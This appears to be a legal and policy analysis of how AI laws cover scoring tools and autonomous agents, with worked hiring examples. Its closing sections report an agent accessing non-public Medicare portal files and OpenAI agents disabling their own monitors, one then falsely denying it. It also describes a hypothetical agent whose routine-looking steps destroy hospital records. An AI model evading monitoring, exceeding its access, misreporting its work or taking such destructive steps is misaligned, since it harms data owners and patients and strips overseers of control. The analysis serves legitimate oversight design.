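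The remaining objection to defining agents by name is that new rules would duplicate existing ones. IMDA itself calls the risks of agents "familiar", since agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. The European Commission believes its existing definitions are enough. A company that uses a hiring agent in the EU may already have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules and data protection law, and a third set of records might not protect anyone further. Rules for the operations agent would duplicate much less, because few of the existing tests cover it.

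Rules for a narrow category of agents would therefore be easier to defend than a general law on agents. They could cover agents that can make lasting changes to other people's systems, money or property, and exempt those already subject to equivalent rules. They could require only a log, limits on access, approval for irreversible steps and a reliable way to stop the agent.

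## The same agents under each definition, and the oversight that follows

An employer scores applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs out of 100. The scoring tool's mark counts for 40 percent of the total, an interview for 35 percent and a written test, which a manager grades, for 25 percent. Anyone who scores at least 70 gets an offer. A second employer uses the same tool and pass mark but weights the tool at 20 percent, the interview at 50 percent and the test at 30 percent.

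Suppose an applicant scores 80 in both the interview and the test. At the first employer, those scores give her 48 points, so she needs a tool score of at least 55 to reach 70. At the second, they give her 64 points, so she needs a tool score of only 30. A low tool score can keep her from getting the job at either company, but her rights depend on which law applies.

| Law | Tool 40, interview 35, test 25 | Tool 20, interview 50, test 30 |
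|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| California's privacy rules | Uncertain: depends on whether a reviewer can change the result | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| New York City's hiring law | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Colorado, stricter draft standard | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado, looser draft standard | Probably covered | Depends on the applicant's other marks |
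| Colorado, rules adopted in November 2026 | Probably covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can often rebut this |

The table assumes that the tool's developers trained it on data, because New York's rules would not cover it otherwise. It leaves out the EU AI Act because recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act whatever the weights.

### Why the weights matter in some places only

People supply most of the marks at both companies, so neither decision is wholly automated. But under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself can be a decision if the employer draws strongly on it. One way to judge this is to calculate how a low score affects an applicant's chances. An applicant who scores 30 on the tool needs an average of almost 97 on the rest at the first employer, which hardly anyone gets, but only 80 at the second. The first employer's practice is therefore close to that of the German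 lenders who refused credit after almost every poor score. The result is still uncertain, because the Court of Justice considered a score that one company passed to another, and this employer may run the tool itself.

The weights make no difference in California, where the rules depend on whether someone reviews the score with the other information and has the authority to change the result. If a spreadsheet adds up the marks and the employer makes offers strictly by the total, nobody at either company does this. The interviewer has judged the applicant but may never have seen the tool's score, and cannot get an offer for someone who finishes on 69. The employer could argue that software has not replaced human decision-making when people supply most of the marks. That is a fair reading of "replace", but California's three conditions concern review of the tool's output, which an interview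 does not provide. The employer could remove the doubt by letting a manager study all three marks and hire someone below 70.

New York City's rule gives the clearest answer, because the tool's 40 percent is the largest of the first employer's three weights and its 20 percent is the smallest of the second's. But the official weights can be a poor guide to how much each mark matters. Suppose the second employer's interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, while the test marks run from 60 to 85 and the tool's scores from 20 to 95. The interview can then separate two applicants by at most 5 points of the total (half of 10), the test by 7.5 and the tool by 15. The tool has the smallest official weight, yet it can change the total by more than the other two criteria together. An inspector could calculate this from the employer's spreadsheet, but the rule refers only to weight, and an employer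 will naturally point to the official figure.

Colorado's stricter draft standard probably covers even the 20 percent score, because the employer cannot claim to have ignored a score that its own formula includes. Under the looser standard, the employer may need evidence that, among other things, the outcome was consistent with the other information, according to the Colorado Department of Law. Two applicants at the second employer might both fail. One has 60 for everything and would have failed without the tool. The other has 80 in the interview and the test but only 25 from the tool, which leaves her on 69. The employer could easily rebut the presumption for the first applicant but would have trouble doing so for the second, because her other marks pointed to an offer. She would therefore have rights that he would not, even though the employer used the same software in the same way for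 both.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November, although they are not yet final. The adopted rules presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The evidence that can rebut this presumption is much the same as under the looser draft standard, but now includes whether the decision-maker had enough time and whether the decision went against the score.

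One of the adopted rules gives an example similar to the second employer's case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She could not rebut it if she had simply hired the top name on a ranked list. The first employer is in a weaker position than this manager, because its formula gives the tool more weight than any other factor.

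The wording Staney quotes suggests that the department dropped the condition that the output match the outcome, as Crenshaw had asked. But it kept a presumption based on the reviewer having seen the score, so the change seems to have widened the presumption, the opposite of what the Chamber of Commerce wanted.

The time requirement may turn out to be the most important addition. Employers buy these tools so that recruiters can work faster, and Staney points out that Colorado now treats speed as evidence. If a log records a recruiter opening 45 applications in six minutes, the employer will struggle to show that she analysed them.

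### Four systems under every test

The next table applies the tests to four of the five example systems. It assumes that a recruiter reads the scoring tool's results before choosing anyone, and that the hiring agent works as it did in the warehouse example, where it dropped 37 people before a recruiter approved eight invitations. The two rows on government use assume that a public body runs the system.

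| Test | Scoring tool | Hiring agent | Purchasing agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: AI system | Covered; arguable if it uses only regression | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act: high-risk use | Covered | Covered | Not covered; arguable for freelancers | Arguable |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk model | Not covered | Covered if its model qualifies | Covered if its model qualifies | Covered if its model qualifies |
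| GDPR, Article 22 | Arguable | Probably covered | Normally not covered | Not covered |
| California's privacy rules | Not covered if the review is real | Probably covered | Not covered; arguable for freelancers | Not covered |
| New York City's hiring law | Depends on its weight | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Presumed covered | Probably covered | Normally not covered | Not covered |
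| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered; arguable for wholesale energy | Not covered |
| US federal high-impact test | Presumed covered | Covered | Normally not covered | Covered where failure threatens health, safety or infrastructure |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable | Normally not covered |
| UETA: electronic agent | Not covered | Arguable | Covered | Only when it deals with another party |

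Most of the laws easily cover the hiring agent that never issues a score, because they refer to recruitment, a decision or an action. The missing score matters mainly in New York City. Under the GDPR and California's rules, the agent is easier to classify than the scoring tool, because a recruiter looks at every score the tool issues but never sees the 37 people the agent dropped.

An employer in Colorado might try to rely on the exclusions for scheduling and summarising. Byte Back counts sixteen kinds of technology that the statute excludes from ADMT. Three of those exclusions depend on a person doing the analysis, so they don't cover an agent that picks candidates by itself. An employer can check whether everyone who answered the agent's questions appeared on the recruiter's screen. If some did not, the agent did more than organise information.

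The presumption in the adopted rules may not help the 37 who were rejected, because it refers to an output that the employer reviewed, and nobody reviewed the output in their cases. They hardly need the presumption, though, since the agent's choice was the only factor in their rejection.

**Purchasing agent.** Laws on automated decisions normally exclude this agent because its suppliers are companies, but a single purchase can change that. Suppose the owner asks it to find a bookkeeper for three months, and it chooses between two self-employed people. California's list of significant decisions includes independent contracting opportunities, so the agent may have denied one to the rejected bookkeeper. The heading of the AI Act's employment entry also refers to access to self-employment, which gives the rejected bookkeeper an argument that the agent was selecting a natural person for work.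 The owner probably sees hiring a bookkeeper as another purchase and would not expect it to bring notices and a right of access.

The word "constraining" in Colorado's definition of material influence raises a more remote possibility. If the purchasing agent spends most of a department's budget on equipment, the manager can afford to hire only one person instead of two. CCIA complained that the statute's broad language could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. That worry seems exaggerated here, because the agent hasn't assessed anyone.

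**The operations agent** has the fewest entries in the table under the laws on decisions, though it could do more harm in an hour than a badly designed scoring tool might do in a year. It is an AI system under EU law, but that brings few duties unless the agent is a safety component or its model has systemic risk. In the United States, the result depends largely on who owns the servers. A federal veterans' hospital would have to test the agent and assess its impact before using it. A private hospital could give the same agent the same access without any duty under the laws in the table. Federal health privacy rules would still require the private hospital to back up patients' records, whatever might cause their loss.

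The four columns show that whether the laws apply depends much more on how the software affects individuals than on how powerful it is. The scoring tool can only display a number, yet it raises an issue under most of the tests.

### How each definition determines the oversight

A definition determines whether there is any oversight and what type it is. If it covers scores, an auditor can count them by group and look for bias. If it covers decisions about people, the person affected can read an explanation and ask for a review. If it covers orders, a firm can set limits on their size and price.

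| What triggers the duties | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| A heavily weighted score (New York City) | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to candidates | Before use |
| A decision about a person (GDPR, California, Colorado) | Notice, explanation and human review or appeal, with exceptions; in the EU, also a legal ground for automating the decision | Partly before the decision, mostly after it |
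| A listed use (EU AI Act) | Risk management, logs, human oversight, security | Before sale and during use, from December 2027 |
| An order (EU trading rules) | Testing, limits, live monitoring, emergency stop | Before and during trading |
| A powerful model (EU AI Act) | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Throughout the model's life, in the Commission's view |

The three laws in the second row differ considerably in what they give a rejected applicant. In Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two American laws, California requires most of the information before the decision, in a notice that explains how the technology works, what part a human plays, whether the output is the only factor and what happens to someone who opts out. Colorado requires only a prominent public notice at that stage, with the details to follow after an unfavorable decision.

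California requires the business to give notice no later than when it collects the personal information it plans to process, which is awkward for the hiring agent. The agent starts collecting when it searches online profiles, before it has contacted anyone, so the 180 people it discards at that stage have no obvious way to receive a notice. The employer could easily post one on its website, but few of those people would have a reason to visit the site.

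California also requires businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that this requirement does not apply to technology used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Employers that rely on this exception, as many will, would have to give rejected applicants information but not an appeal. Colorado requires human review unless it would be commercially unreasonable.

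Staney lists Colorado's adopted deadlines as 30 days to explain a rejection, 15 to answer a request for more information, 10 to confirm a request for human review and 45 to complete the review. The explanation may have to say how much the score counted. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The first employer in the weighted example would similarly have to disclose its 40 percent weighting. The law firm Seyfarth thought the draft rules might require significantly more compliance work than the statute alone suggests.

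Most of the timetable has not yet taken effect. Staney reports that a court order in xAI's lawsuit suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. In early December 2026, only the GDPR and New York City's law bind an employer that uses the hiring agent to reject people, because the compliance dates in California and Colorado are both 1 January 2027.

Most of these duties transfer poorly from one kind of system to another. A bias audit of the operations agent would have no groups to compare, and an emergency stop adds little to a scoring tool that only displays numbers. The controls on trading orders transfer best, because deletions, payments and emails all involve something software can count. A hospital could limit how many files its agent deletes in a day without knowing why it deletes them.

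### A harmful sequence of harmless steps

Suppose a hospital asks the operations agent to reduce its storage costs. On Monday the agent deletes some old backups, which is safe because the live files still exist. On Tuesday it reduces how long the cloud keeps deleted files from 90 days to seven, a common setting. On Wednesday it switches off an alert for missing backups that has given a false alarm every night for a month. On Thursday it deletes a folder of live files that appears to be a copy of another folder. It isn't a copy, and seven days later the cloud erases the last version of several thousand patients' records.

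Each action would have been harmless without the others, and an engineer approving them one at a time might well have agreed to all four. A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions might not have helped either, because the agent could still have undone its deletion on Thursday. The cloud's automatic clean-up took the irreversible step a week later, without any agent involved.

Duties that attach to decisions don't apply here, because nobody received a decision that they could ask to have explained. Limits designed for trading orders would catch the deletions only if the hospital applied them to the total number of files deleted over the week. An emergency stop would not bring the files back, although someone who noticed within seven days could restore them. The model's developer can test whether it tends to be careless with files, but doesn't know how this hospital arranges its backups.

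Risk management has the best chance if it covers the state of the system and not just each action. The hospital could require at least two recoverable copies of every patient record at all times, and use separate software to check this after each change. The check would have stopped the agent on Monday if the backups were the only second copies. The AI Act would require the provider to manage such risks only if the agent counted as high-risk, which is uncertain.

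The same problem can arise in hiring. Suppose the hiring agent puts candidates through five stages, including a profile check, a deadline for replying and a choice of interview times. Each stage keeps 95 percent of the men and 90 percent of the women. The impact ratio at each stage is about 0.95, well above the traditional warning level of 0.8. After all five stages, 77 percent of the men remain but only 59 percent of the women, and the ratio is 0.76.

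New York's bias audit is well suited to finding this pattern, because the auditor can compare the people who entered the process with those who reached the end. Separate audits of each stage would miss it, and so would an explanation given to one applicant. A woman who asks why she was dropped might be told, accurately, that she took more than a day to reply. That sounds reasonable, and she cannot see that the other four stages also favoured men. Colorado's explanations and reviews would therefore give her more rights than she would have in New York, but they would be less likely to reveal the pattern. The employer in New York could still publish the ratio without changing anything.

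Audits, limits on total deletions and counts of recoverable copies are useful here because they cover the combined result of an agent's steps. Approvals, explanations and limits on single orders cover one step at a time, and each step may look fine on its own.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government site with data about the national health insurance scheme. The government later revealed that the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Officials said it was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the incident, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about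 the delay.

Most of the laws compared here do not apply to an Australian portal, but an agent could do the same to a health agency's website in Paris or Denver. The agent was doing research and made no decisions about patients, so Article 22 of the GDPR and the rules in California, New York and Colorado would not have covered it. General research is also not a listed use under the AI Act. The American federal test for high-impact AI applies to an agency's own use of AI, and the portal's owner was not using the agent.

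The EU's rules on models with systemic risk come closest to applying, but OpenAI could rely on the research and development exemption if the agent was still in testing. Even a prompt incident report under those rules would have gone to the regulator, so the portal's owner might not have heard of the breach any sooner.

NIST's test of persistent changes would also fit this incident poorly. An agent with internet access could probably make such changes, but the reported harm here was that it read files it should not have reached, and reading a file changes nothing. A law limited to agents that can make lasting changes to other people's systems would be too narrow if a company could avoid it by giving its agent read-only tools. It should also refer to unauthorised access.

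Computer misuse law applies to unauthorised access whether a person typed the commands or software generated them. Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation. Liability under both laws depends on a person's or a company's state of mind. In Australia, the prosecution has to prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent cannot be guilty of an offence, and an employee who asked for health research probably did not intend any unauthorised access.

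A company cannot rely on that defence indefinitely. Under the Australian code, prosecutors can attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. If a developer kept running agents that it knew had broken into other systems, it would find it harder to describe the next case as unforeseen. But a law based on intention offers little to the victim of a first incident. The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act is meant to fill this gap.

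Data security law also applies, but mainly to the organisation whose system was entered. Privacy laws in Australia and the EU require organisations to protect the personal information they hold and to report certain breaches. If an agent could reach non-public files, the portal's security deserves examination. These laws do not generally require an intruder to notify the system's owner, so they may not have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government sooner. They would apply more directly to OpenAI if it had kept copies of files that identified people, but might hardly apply if the files contained only statistics.

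### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents disabled or weakened the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour. Both agents were doing internal coding work, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October an agent that had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat application switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project. It then falsely denied this to the programmer, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports.

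OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents might have followed their instructions too zealously, or they might have had a tendency to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal fits the first case fairly well, because alerts that arrive as chat messages could appear to break an instruction not to send any. The false denial is harder to explain this way, but language models also make false statements about their own work when nothing is at stake, so it does not prove that the agent was hiding something. The company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with its monitoring switched off.

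Fewer laws apply to these cases than to the Medicare breach. The agents made no decision about a person and placed no order. They worked on OpenAI's own systems with access that OpenAI had given them, so there is no outside victim under computer misuse law. The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule would not apply either, because the agents took no action against a third party. Data security law would apply only if the missing alerts had exposed personal information.

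The EU's rules on systemic-risk models are again the most relevant, since an agent that disables its monitoring is an obvious example of possible loss of control. These incidents are also a good test of the Commission's view that a developer's duties last throughout a model's life. If the rules covered a model only when customers used it, they would not cover the developer's internal use of its agents, which may have unusually wide access.

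Financial rules handle such a case more simply. If a trading agent switched off a firm's alerts, the firm would be breaching the EU requirement to monitor its trading in real time. A supervisor would not need to know whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction. The firm would have failed to keep its controls working and would have to fix them before it continued trading.

Most of the oversight described above also relies on records. An auditor in New York needs the hiring agent's log to count the applicants it rejected, and an employer in Colorado needs it to explain why. If the agent can edit or stop that log, both duties may go unmet without anyone noticing. Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute, as the programmer at OpenAI discovered. The access controls outside the language model that Nannini and colleagues recommend would also help. An agent without permission to change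 its monitor cannot switch it off, whether a badly worded instruction or something more serious leads it to try.
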